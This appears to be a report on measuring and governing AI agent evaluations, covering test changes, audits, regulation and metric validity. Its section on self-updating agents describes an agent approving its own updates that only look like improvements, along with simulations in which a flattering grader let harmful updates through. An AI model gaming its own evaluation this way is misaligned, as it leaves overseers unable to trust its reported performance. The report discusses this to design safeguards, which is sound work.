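Tests need repairs, so a programme has to allow changes to them. A workable rule is that anyone may propose a change, but somebody outside the team that builds the agent must approve it, preferably before anyone knows how it affects the scores. The evaluators then run the old and new versions of the test side by side, give the new one its own version number, and record the change in a public log.

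The log should add new entries without overwriting old ones. In Batzner and colleagues' database, nobody can edit a record once the maintainers have accepted it, and corrections and retractions are separate entries. The database keeps two scores for LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, because they came from different harnesses. METR's published corrections to its time horizons follow the same principle.

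Sometimes a rule has to change in the middle of an evaluation. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, describes one case where the evaluators changed a time limit after the start but before the relevant scoring. The record gives the decision under both versions of the rules, so a reader can see that the change did not affect it. The project's software also replayed all 11 of its audit bundles and reproduced every saved decision.

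### Who builds, tests and decides

*The AI Evaluability Gap* divides the work between producers of evidence (such as engineers), verifiers (such as internal auditors) and adjudicators (such as a board that sets thresholds and settles conflicts). This division resembles financial auditing. El Filali and Bedar also argue for involving people outside engineering because thresholds and grading rules encode how much risk an organisation accepts. For example, whether a support agent may give wrong refund advice in 2% of cases is a business decision, even if an engineer enters the threshold.

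A firm with five employees can't have three separate departments, but it can at least prevent the person who decides on a release from editing the grader, and it can have an outsider check one evaluation a year. Internal separation has limits in larger firms too, because everyone involved has the same employer.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors to examine leading AI developers. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing, although the proposed safeguards would also constrain those organisations.

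### Outside access and rerunning

An auditor can start by recomputing the score from the stored verdicts, which takes the least work. Regrading the stored attempts takes more, and rerunning the agent takes the most. A rerun also needs a standard of agreement, because scores differ between runs even when both are done correctly. In the earlier example of 100 tasks with eight attempts each, a rerun score within 3.8 points of the original is consistent with it.

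Rerunning an evaluation can reveal errors that don't show in the score. Batzner and colleagues repeated official evaluations of three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the results item by item. On one benchmark, the Pythia model's official answers were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real but mostly wrong answers. On another, the two runs used different questions because the order of the data had changed. Neither cause could have been found from the averages alone.

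Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor sees and how much they take on trust. They regard the first as the best current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They also want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a finding about an agent might lapse when the vendor changes the agent's model.

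### A quarterly record

The following record is for an invented customer-support agent. It uses the 100-task example, in which one run's score has a standard error of 1.4 points.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Has the agent got worse since July? |
| Agent | Version 5.2 (July: 5.1), with the vendor's dated model name and hashes of the prompt and tool files |
| Test | Harness 2.4 and suite 3.0, unchanged since July; 100 tasks, eight attempts each |
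| Grader | Judge 4 (July: judge 3, whose model the vendor will withdraw in November) |
| Raw data | 800 transcripts with seeds, dates and verdicts; hash of the archive; version of the analysis code |
| Exclusions | None. Six attempts crashed with their containers, and the team reran them once, as planned |
| Rules, set on 1 September | Compute a 95% interval for the change on these tasks. If it lies wholly below zero, restore the old version within a day. If not, but it includes a fall of 5 points or more, accept no new customers and repeat both versions within three weeks. Otherwise, continue |
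| Scores as first computed | July 62.0% (judge 3), October 57.0% (judge 4) |
| Grader check | Judge 4 on July's attempts: 28 passes became failures and 4 failures became passes, giving 59.0%. Judge 3 on October's attempts: 59.9% |
| Recalibrated change | From 59.0% to 57.0%, a fall of 2.0 points (interval −5.8 to +1.8) |
| Reference agent | Open model on the firm's own hardware: 52.0% in July, 51.4% in October, both with judge 4 |
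| Decision, 9 October | Keep version 5.2, accept no new customers, repeat both versions by 30 October |
| Responsible | Evaluation team (test), internal audit (check), head of customer service (decision) |
| Correction log | July's score is 59.0% on judge 4's scale. The original 62.0% stays on file |

Without the grader check, the firm would have restored the old version, because the scores as first computed fell by 5.0 points, with an interval from −8.8 to −1.2. But judge 4 is about 3 points stricter than judge 3 on both rounds. When the same judge grades both rounds, the remaining fall is within the noise, though the estimate is still too uncertain to rule out a real fall. If the repeat gives the same estimate, the interval narrows to between −4.7 and +0.7, and the firm can accept new customers again.

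The record doesn't show which judge is more accurate. To find out, the firm would need people to grade a sample of the attempts.

### Laboratories and factories

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with similar problems. Laboratories *calibrate* an instrument by comparing it with a reference of known value. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines *traceability* as an unbroken chain of such calibrations to recognised standards, with the uncertainty stated at each stage. For example, a factory might check its scales with weights that a calibration laboratory has compared with those of a national institute. Linking successive versions of a task suite creates a similar chain, and in both the error grows with each link.

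Between calibrations, laboratories measure a *check standard* and plot the results on a control chart. NIST's *Measurement Process Characterization*, a chapter of its engineering handbook, says that the check standard should be an object that is stable, always available and similar to the items the laboratory usually measures. According to NIST's *SOP 17* (2019), a chart that stays within its limits shows that the process is consistent with the laboratory's past experience. The chart would not reveal an error that has been the same size from the start.

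Factories also study the *repeatability* and *reproducibility* of measurements, typically by having several people measure the same parts several times. The spread within one person's measurements shows repeatability, and the differences between people show reproducibility. The NIST handbook uses "reproducibility" for day-to-day variation, and warns that this often exceeds the short-term variation of a precise instrument. An evaluator can run such a study by having three graders each score the same 50 stored attempts twice, on different days.

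The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing and calibration laboratories to be impartial, validate their methods, evaluate their uncertainty and keep records detailed enough for somebody to repeat the work. When they amend a record, they must keep the original and note who changed what, and when. These requirements apply to agent evaluations with little modification.

The check standard carries over only in part. Stored attempts work well for checking graders, but checking the harness, containers and tasks requires a live agent, and no reference agent is certain to stay available and unchanged. Vendors withdrew four of Sarkar's eight models within ten weeks of the measurements. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. In 42%, the model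 had been retired before publication or was due to be retired within two years after it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) notes that even while a model is on sale, customers often can't verify that it is the one answering them.

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving models with public weights. For a reference agent, the firm must also keep the software and hardware that run the model. An archived agent becomes less useful as tasks get harder, because once it fails nearly all of them, its score can hardly fall when the harness breaks. An evaluator therefore needs to add stronger reference agents from time to time, and run each alongside its predecessor before relying on it.

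Physical standards can drift as well. Until 2019 a metal cylinder near Paris defined the kilogram, and over a century its mass and the masses of its official copies diverged by about 50 micrograms. Metrologists noticed because they had several copies to compare. Comparing two or three reference agents from different developers would let an evaluator detect drift in the same way.

### Who checks the tests?

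Unlike a weight on a scale, AI models adapt to their tests, because developers train them to do well. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) argues that every metric therefore loses value under pressure. Replacing a worn-out benchmark helps only until developers and models adapt to the next one. The paper concludes that measurement systems should themselves be under continuous oversight.

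One proposal is to base oversight on procedures, such as who decides and what counts as evidence of harm, more than on fixed targets. It also recommends using several measures that constrain each other, because a single score hides trade-offs, and studying why a metric failed before replacing it. In practice, this means independent reviews of whether tests still track what matters, evaluators with different incentives, and a sunset clause that makes a benchmark invalid unless someone revalidates it. Warning signs include sudden saturation and benchmark gains that do not show up in real use.

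The Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror, is an example of an unchecked instrument. The contractor had tested the mirror with badly calibrated equipment, and nobody made an effective independent check.

The sunset clause is the most useful of these ideas, because it forces a review even when nobody has noticed a problem. Preferring procedures to fixed targets is harder to reconcile with rules set in advance, because a panel that can reinterpret the evidence can also excuse a bad result. A firm can combine the two by fixing its metric and threshold for a year and letting a panel revise them only for the next year. Using several metrics creates more false alarms and more chances to pick the flattering one, so the firm should state in its plan how it will combine them. The essay does not test its proposals, and Gasser and colleagues say that existing institutions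 cannot yet work this way.

*The AI Evaluability Gap* starts from the decision instead of the test. A firm should take a decision *D* only if its confidence that the evidence *E* justifies it exceeds a threshold fixed in advance:

Conf(*D* | *E*) > *τ*(*D*).

The threshold is higher when a mistake would do more harm. Two hospitals might use the same diagnostic system and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced it in a randomised rollout, logs every case in which a doctor overrules it, and keeps records that others can check. The other has only the accuracy figure. According to the paper, only the first can defend a confident decision to keep using the system.

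It lists six properties of good evidence: the firm can observe the relevant outcomes; it can attribute them to the system; it can intervene to test causes or correct failures; outsiders can verify the analysis; stated confidence matches how often the firm is right; and the evidence is still current.

The formula can't be applied as it stands because the paper doesn't specify how to calculate the confidence or combine different kinds of evidence. Matching confidence to results is also slow when decisions are rare. It takes about 20 decisions, or five years of quarterly reviews, to tell a firm that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 65% of the time. The paper has no empirical test and does not cover manipulated evidence, which it acknowledges as a serious omission. The list is still useful for finding gaps.

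### Agents that update themselves

Some agents now rewrite their own prompts, memories and tools. If such an agent also has a say in how its updates are tested, it can approve changes that only look like improvements. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes the following procedure:

1. Freeze the proposed update, so that nobody can tune it further.
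2. Test it on fresh tasks that played no part in its development.
3. Require a worthwhile improvement over the current version on at least one main goal.
4. Require that no protected ability falls by more than a set amount below a fixed reference version.
5. Check hard limits, such as permissions, that no score can offset.
6. Release it to a small share of traffic, with someone other than the agent able to stop it.

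Comparing each update with a fixed reference prevents slow decline. If each update only had to be within 2 points of its predecessor, ten updates could lower the score by 20 points. When the reference needs replacing, the new one must pass a *bridge test* against the old one. If the rules allow a 2-point loss against the current reference and a 1-point loss at each of three replacements, the total loss since the original is at most 5 points.

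Lonkar also corrects for a grader that flatters the update. With scores between 0 and 1, the improvement that counts is

*d̄* − √(2 ln(1/*e*)/*n*) − [ *w̄* + √(8 ln(1/*c*)/*m*) ].

Here *d̄* is the average improvement the everyday grader reports on *n* tasks, and *w̄* is how much it overstates the improvement compared with a trusted grader on *m* other tasks. The square-root terms allow for chance, with error risks *e* and *c*. Suppose the grader reports an improvement of 20 points and overstates it by 5. With 20,000 tasks in each sample and error risks of 0.5%, only about 8 of the 20 points count.

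The permitted error risks shrink with each test, and those for the tenth test are a hundredth of those for the first. The numbering never restarts, so an agent cannot keep proposing changes until one passes by luck.

In simulations where the grader overstated improvements by 25 points, a rule that didn't correct for this bias accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten updates. The corrected rule accepted no harmful updates. But when Lonkar measured the bias on unrepresentative tasks, it appeared to be only 5 points, and the corrected rule failed in all 3,000 series.

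Nobody has reported a trial on a real agent, and the required sample sizes look prohibitive. To reliably pass a first update that beats the threshold by 10 points, the procedure needs up to 84,564 paired comparisons for each metric. With two attempts per comparison, at about $14 per attempt as in the Terminal-Bench run described earlier, this comes to $2.4 million. Few suites have more than a few hundred tasks, let alone fresh ones for every update. The bounds assume the worst case, so better statistical methods could reduce these numbers a great deal. Separating proposal from test, keeping a fixed reference and running bridge tests are worth doing even without the formula.

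### Objections

One objection is cost. In the quarterly example, running the reference agent doubles the number of attempts, and people have to write the plan and check the results. Storage is cheap compared with repeating work. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A firm can match the effort to the stakes. A change of wording may need only a manifest and stored attempts, while an agent that can move money justifies a reference agent and an outside check.

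The need for secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because developers can train on published tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests that independent bodies should keep the test sets under controlled access. Brundage and colleagues describe auditors who read sensitive material on a company's premises under a nondisclosure agreement. The public has to trust the auditor while the tasks are secret, but an evaluator can publish a hash of the task files at the start and release the tasks after retiring them, so that anyone can then check that the files weren't altered.

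An audit of existing records can reveal which claims lack strong support. Sarkar's audit needed no new measurements, and only one of the seven claims and assumptions it examined remained strongly supported. That is a single case, and it depended on someone using the records. Critics may still expect paperwork without insight, because a programme can document a meaningless metric perfectly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

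A firm can test whether its records are usable by picking an old score at random each quarter and giving the files to someone who didn't work on it. If that person can't reproduce the score and name the decision it led to within a day, the firm knows which records to improve. If most of the sampled scores led to no decision, the firm should run fewer evaluations.

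## What do laws, standards and company policies require?

Laws and standards increasingly require organisations to keep testing AI systems after release. Few specify how often, and hardly any mention statistical uncertainty or how to compare scores after a test changes. A firm can therefore comply with most of them even if its evaluations are too noisy or too old to reveal a decline in performance.

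The table compares six sets of rules. Three apply to companies that make or sell AI: the European Union's AI Act, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53, a law aimed mainly at the largest developers. M-25-21, a 2025 memo from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), binds federal agencies. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard for managing AI within an organisation. SR 11-7 is 2011 guidance from US regulators on the statistical models banks use, for example to decide on loans.

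| Rules | What someone must assess again | How often | By whom | Uncertainty or comparability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Performance of a high-risk system in use | Throughout its lifetime, with no set interval | The provider | Not mentioned |
| EU code of practice | Severe risks from a general-purpose model | At least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Evaluations must be rigorous and reproducible |
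| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | At each new or substantially modified model; every three months for internal use, or on another reasonable schedule | The developer | Not mentioned |
| OMB memo M-25-21 | Performance and risks of high-impact systems | Ongoing, with no set interval | The agency | Agencies must look for changes in how a system functions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever the organisation decides to monitor | At intervals it plans itself | The organisation, and an outside auditor if it wants a certificate | Methods must give valid results |
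| SR 11-7 (2011) | Every model in use | At least once a year | Staff independent of the model's developers | Banks compare predictions with outcomes and allow for model uncertainty |

### The EU's duty to monitor

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to collect and analyse data on the system's performance, check that it still meets the Act's requirements, and identify any need for corrective action. The monitoring need only be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the article doesn't set a sample size or a maximum acceptable decline in performance.

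Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the AI job interviewer that Zhang and Esposito studied would probably fall under this duty if a company sold it in the EU. A provider could arguably comply by tracking only the raw average of its reviewers' scores. However, a change of reviewers hid the agent's improvement in that study, and it can just as easily hide a decline.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

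The monitoring duty in Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026 because it was not postponed. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, three months before the first systems must comply. The template is the obvious place to set minimum rules on uncertainty and on changes to tests.

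A system already on the market when the requirements begin to apply must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The design-change condition is poorly suited to drift, because new users or an unannounced change by the vendor can make an agent less reliable without clearly changing its design.

Another provision may help when vendors change models without notice. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could ask for dated model versions and advance notice of changes, though the amended EU text lists neither.

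When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules, with some exceptions. The office can inspect premises, appoint outside auditors, demand access to the system, and order the company to keep data and documents. Such an order can't recover attempts the company has already deleted, which is one more reason to store them from the start.

### Rules for the largest developers

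Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. They can use the code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that has signed the code's safety chapter doesn't have to update its six-monthly report if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. The developer can only know this by testing, so the exemption makes sense only if it already monitors its models. The code also provides for lighter, automated tests between full assessments, at trigger points the developer chooses.

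SB 53's requirements depend more on events, such as model releases. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the developer decides what counts as a substantial modification. It must also review its safety framework at least once a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028.

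These laws address severe harm, so they would not have required anyone to detect the faults in Claude Code described earlier. A customer who wants to know whether an agent still works has to rely on their own tests or their contract with the vendor.

The first safety frameworks of the leading developers had more precise triggers for new evaluations. They relied on *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's, from September 2023, set the threshold at a fourfold increase, and in May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning, and Anthropic lengthened its interval to six months in October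 2024. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

The three thresholds range from twofold to sixfold growth, which suggests that nobody had good evidence about how much growth should trigger a new test. A threshold for training compute also misses improvements that need no training. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed how a harness handled the model's memory.

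A six-month or yearly interval may be too long, depending on what is drifting. The drift rate from the interview study implies a typical error of about 0.44 SD after six months without testing, and 0.62 SD after a year. The agent improved by 0.53 SD over the whole study, so an annual test would provide very little information about its current state. The error estimates are only a rough guide, because they assume that one agent's drift continued at the same rate for far longer than anyone measured it.

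The capabilities of a fixed model should change less, but new models arrive quickly. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, the best time horizons grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. A developer that reviews its risk thresholds once a year could therefore be applying them to much stronger models than it had in mind. Event triggers seem essential for evaluating dangerous capabilities, but a deployed agent also needs to be evaluated on a regular schedule.

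### Does evaluation need a legal basis?

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that even sophisticated buyers neglect evaluation when nobody requires it. Its example is a prominent US law school that nearly bought an AI platform under a contract that banned any "test or review" of it. The school got the clause removed at the last minute.

The US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to ensure that their contracts let them test AI tools for public-facing or high-stakes uses. Agencies must test high-impact systems under realistic conditions before deployment, assess the expected benefits and risks, have an independent reviewer within the agency check the assessment, and monitor the systems after deployment.

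Ho and colleagues argue that this approach should go further because static benchmarks can't capture real users or drift, and private companies have strong incentives to evaluate too little. They also cite US law, which already requires the government to measure how well its programmes and contractors perform, so agencies need not wait for a new AI statute. They propose matching the method to the risk, using pilots, randomised trials, quality checks and continuing measurement of performance. They see independence and funding as the main obstacles.

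The argument is convincing for public agencies. The laws it relies on do not directly bind private firms, although Ho and colleagues also hope to inform private practice. Even for agencies, some duties come from executive memos, which are easy to change. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration replaced the previous administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI categories with a single "high-impact" category, though it kept much of the testing requirements.

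The 2024 memo required agencies to monitor for "degradation" and the 2025 memo for "changes to" a system's functionality. An agency can detect either only if it knows how much the scores of an unchanged system vary, so a legal duty to monitor doesn't by itself make a test informative.

### Official advice on statistics

The most detailed official advice on uncertainty comes from NIST and is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors.

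The companion report by Keller and colleagues, AI 800-3, recommends considering *generalised linear mixed models* for estimating performance beyond a benchmark's own questions. Like the Rasch model, these regressions estimate question difficulty and model ability together. They can give narrower valid intervals than averaging the scores, but they require more assumptions about the data.

These regressions also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which an average alone cannot do. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On the set involving small tables of data, they were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more from question to question. On the set about logical fallacies, they showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain relatively more from new questions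 in the first set and from repeated attempts in the second.

Evaluating agents requires more than advice on benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study agent reliability, urges NIST to make reliability an objective of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its guide to automated testing. It considers many of the guide's practices useful for agents, but notes that agents' reliability, harnesses and test environments raise further problems.

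NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers agents. It describes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Organisations can apply it as needed, so it does not specify how often they should test.

ISO/IEC 42001 is broader but less demanding about measurement. An organisation chooses what to monitor, how and when, and an auditor can check that it follows its plan, but the plan could still rely on a noisy metric. The laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 would be a better model for the measurements because it covers uncertainty.

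### What practitioners told NIST

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, collected the difficulties that organisations face after release. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, companies, universities and civil society. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring:

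- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether its infrastructure provides consistent service.
- **Human factors:** how people interact with it, and whether its outputs are clear and of high quality.
- **Security:** whether it is vulnerable to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and internal rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** its wider effects on people.

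The methods in this report mostly concern functionality. In this area, participants wanted better ways to compare models, establish a baseline, and decide how large a deviation should trigger action. They also had trouble detecting drift, paying for long-term tracking, and finding correct answers to check the system's outputs against. One participant said that measuring and recording uncertainty was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

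Other problems were organisational. Some participants could not tell who was responsible for fixing an incident or what to do after an anomaly. Companies had little incentive to report failures, and monitoring logs could expose private information. One participant complained that a study of users could wait months for approval, even when it was exempt from full ethical review.

Rao and colleagues do not specify a monitoring schedule. Participants asked whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous, and whether testing should happen after certain events or on set dates. Another question, from a paper in the review, is when to stop re-evaluating, for instance once a more powerful model has replaced the old one.

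The report collects opinions, and the number of comments on a topic depends partly on who attended the workshops. Its literature review ended in June 2025, before much of the relevant research was published. Some of the gaps now have at least partial answers, such as Zhang and Esposito's formula for the testing interval. Others already had answers when the workshops took place, since control charts have provided thresholds for a century, so part of the problem is that practitioners do not use existing methods. Better statistics will not help with staff shortages, weak incentives or a vendor that hides its changes.

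### Would fixed rules lock in poor metrics?

One objection to stricter rules is that they would force firms to keep using bad measures. Participants in the NIST workshops cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target. One paper in the review warned that standards written today are unlikely to suffice in a year. Rule-making can also be slow, as when the deadline for the EU's monitoring template moved by 19 months. A benchmark written into law could be saturated by the time the law took effect.

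Secret government tests would reduce the incentive to train for them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a NIST centre and kept private. But a private test can also saturate or measure the wrong thing, and this is harder for outsiders to notice.

The objection applies strongly to laws that name a benchmark or a passing score, but much less to laws that regulate how firms measure. SR 11-7 called for a yearly review of every model but did not specify the metric. A similar rule for agents could require firms to report an uncertainty interval and version numbers with each score, and to run old and new tests side by side before switching.

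Firms could still choose a flattering metric, though outside approval and a sunset clause would make that harder. Buyers would also still find it hard to compare different firms' scores, but a common benchmark that no longer measures anything useful would not help them either.

Requiring a minimum score without rules on uncertainty can lead to wrong pass or fail decisions, even if the metric is good. Suppose a law requires an agent to succeed in at least 90% of cases, and firms test on 200 independent cases. An agent with a true success rate of 91% would fail about a quarter of the time. One with a true rate of 89% would pass more than a third of the time, or about three-quarters of the time if the firm could run the test up to three times and report the best result.

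## Can a precise and stable score still mislead?

Testing on 10,000 cases instead of 200 would prevent most of those wrong decisions, but a larger sample doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

Suppose a firm scores its customer-support agent by the share of conversations it closes without calling in a person. The agent closes 9,000 of 10,000, so its score is 90%, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. The firm then phones a random sample of all these customers and finds that only 70% had their problem solved. The next update makes the agent end difficult conversations sooner. The score rises to 93%, while the share of solved problems falls to 66%. An auditor could reproduce both scores, and a control chart set to detect declines would not raise an alarm.

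The firm's score is *reliable*, because repeating the measurement gives nearly the same result, but it isn't *valid*, because it doesn't measure what the firm wants to know. In the measurement equation, bootstrap intervals quantify the uncertainty from the noise *ε*, and recalibration corrects for the instrument's effect *m*. Validity depends on whether *θ* was the right quantity to estimate, which more data from the same test can't show.

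A score's reliability limits its validity. If agents' scores in two rounds correlate at *r*, the score's correlation with any outside outcome can't exceed √*r*, except by chance. For example, if *r* is 0.64, the limit is 0.8.

A score can also be valid for one use and not for another. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 matched or beat the professional on 8.3% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the team tried AI judges instead, the judges ranked the models correctly but scored Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high and GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. A customer could have relied on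 those scores to choose between the models, but not to estimate how much freelance work agents can take over.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the standard for employees. Graded by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

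The project grew out of one researcher's attempt to automate his own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed picking tasks that people do regularly and periodically checking how well AI does them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an earlier round in October in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

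The October score was the share of rubric items that a model's work met, and the items were ones Epoch AI would use to judge an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a failed task because a manager would have rejected or sent back every output. A model can meet a high share of items and still finish very few jobs. With a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent items, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a similar contrast on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks built from emails, meeting transcripts and other office files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of criteria than any other model, but met all of them on just 3% of tasks.

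The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks if the November round was about as small as October's. With 11 tasks, the gap would be significant at the 5% level in a paired test only if the standard deviation of the per-task gaps was below about 25 points. That standard deviation could easily be larger when the tasks are as different as drawing a chart and designing an experiment.

If the two rounds used the same tasks and rubric, their results also suggest that OpenAI's update did little for this kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same 65% as its predecessor, although it gained about five points on the index. User feedback is consistent with this. Mowshowitz found that most of it was negative, although several people working on hard mathematics and science praised the new model. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, which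 few benchmarks test.

Another test of professional work gave the opposite order. GDPx has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. Its makers chose these fields because they expect advanced models to be most valuable there. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it reports that the model is bad at software engineering. Both rankings could be right, because "real work" covers many different abilities. A firm whose work resembles neither set of tasks can't tell from either ranking which model to buy.

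Averages hide such differences within an index too. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### AgentPulse: a tight interval around chosen weights

Some evaluators try to improve validity by combining benchmarks with other evidence. For example, *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) rates 50 agents using 18 signals grouped into four factors. The conformal intervals described earlier are based on these scores.

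| Factor | Weight | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark performance | 0.35 | Published scores on five benchmarks, or 0.5 if an agent has none |
| Adoption | 0.25 | Stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, downloads, installs in the code editor VS Code |
| Community sentiment | 0.20 | The tone of posts on sites such as Bluesky, Reddit and Hacker News |
| Ecosystem health | 0.20 | Number of contributors, share of reported issues closed, time since the last update, user rating |

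Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the composite is their weighted sum. Claude Code, for example, scores 0.824 on benchmarks, 0.368 on adoption and 0.580 on sentiment, and its composite is 0.602.

Only 11 of the agents have published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Among these agents, the composite's rank correlation with the SWE-bench results is 0.03. Benchmark performance alone has a correlation of 0.95, which is unsurprising because it includes SWE-bench. With only 11 agents, the 95% interval for the composite's correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.6, so the composite could have a moderate positive or negative correlation with coding ability.

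Much of the mismatch comes from missing data. OpenAI's Codex was second on SWE-bench, but Gao and colleagues found no public repository, package or extension for it, so it gets zero for adoption. If Codex had Claude Code's adoption score, its composite would rise by 0.092. The researchers acknowledge that such zeros reflect what they can observe, not quality, but the composite still counts them as if nobody used the product.

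The main evidence offered for the composite's validity is a comparison between part of it and data that this part doesn't use. A score combining only benchmarks and sentiment had a correlation of 0.52 with GitHub stars across the 35 agents with public repositories, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. The correlation was 0.49 with the number of Stack Overflow questions and 0.44 with VS Code installs, but 24 of the 35 agents had no installs.

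Leaving out the factors that contain GitHub data was a sensible precaution, but stars measure attention, and people may star an agent because it is famous or free. The test therefore supports using the two factors to predict popularity among developers, but it doesn't show that the full composite identifies agents that work well. Gao and colleagues suggest a survey of developers' preferences as a stronger test.

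The composite nevertheless looks very precise. In 1,000 bootstrap resamples, no top-20 agent's median score moved by more than 0.018. But the procedure resamples only the social-media posts and keeps the benchmark results, the adoption data and all four weights fixed, so the interval reflects only how much the score would change with a different sample of posts. Since sentiment has a weight of 0.20, a movement of 0.018 in the composite corresponds to 0.09 in sentiment.

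The researchers chose the weights by judgment, and a different choice can change the ranking. Claude Code leads Cline, an open-source coding agent, by 0.602 to 0.585. Raising the weight of adoption from 0.25 to 0.35, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, puts Cline ahead by 0.581 to 0.571. Gao and colleagues tested changes of this size and found that no agent moved by more than one rank. The ranking is therefore fairly stable near the chosen weights, but that isn't evidence that the weights are right. Dropping adoption raises the correlation with SWE-bench from 0.03 to 0.57. Resampling can't determine which weights are right, because that depends on whether the reader wants a capable agent or a popular, well-maintained one.

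### When the score becomes a target

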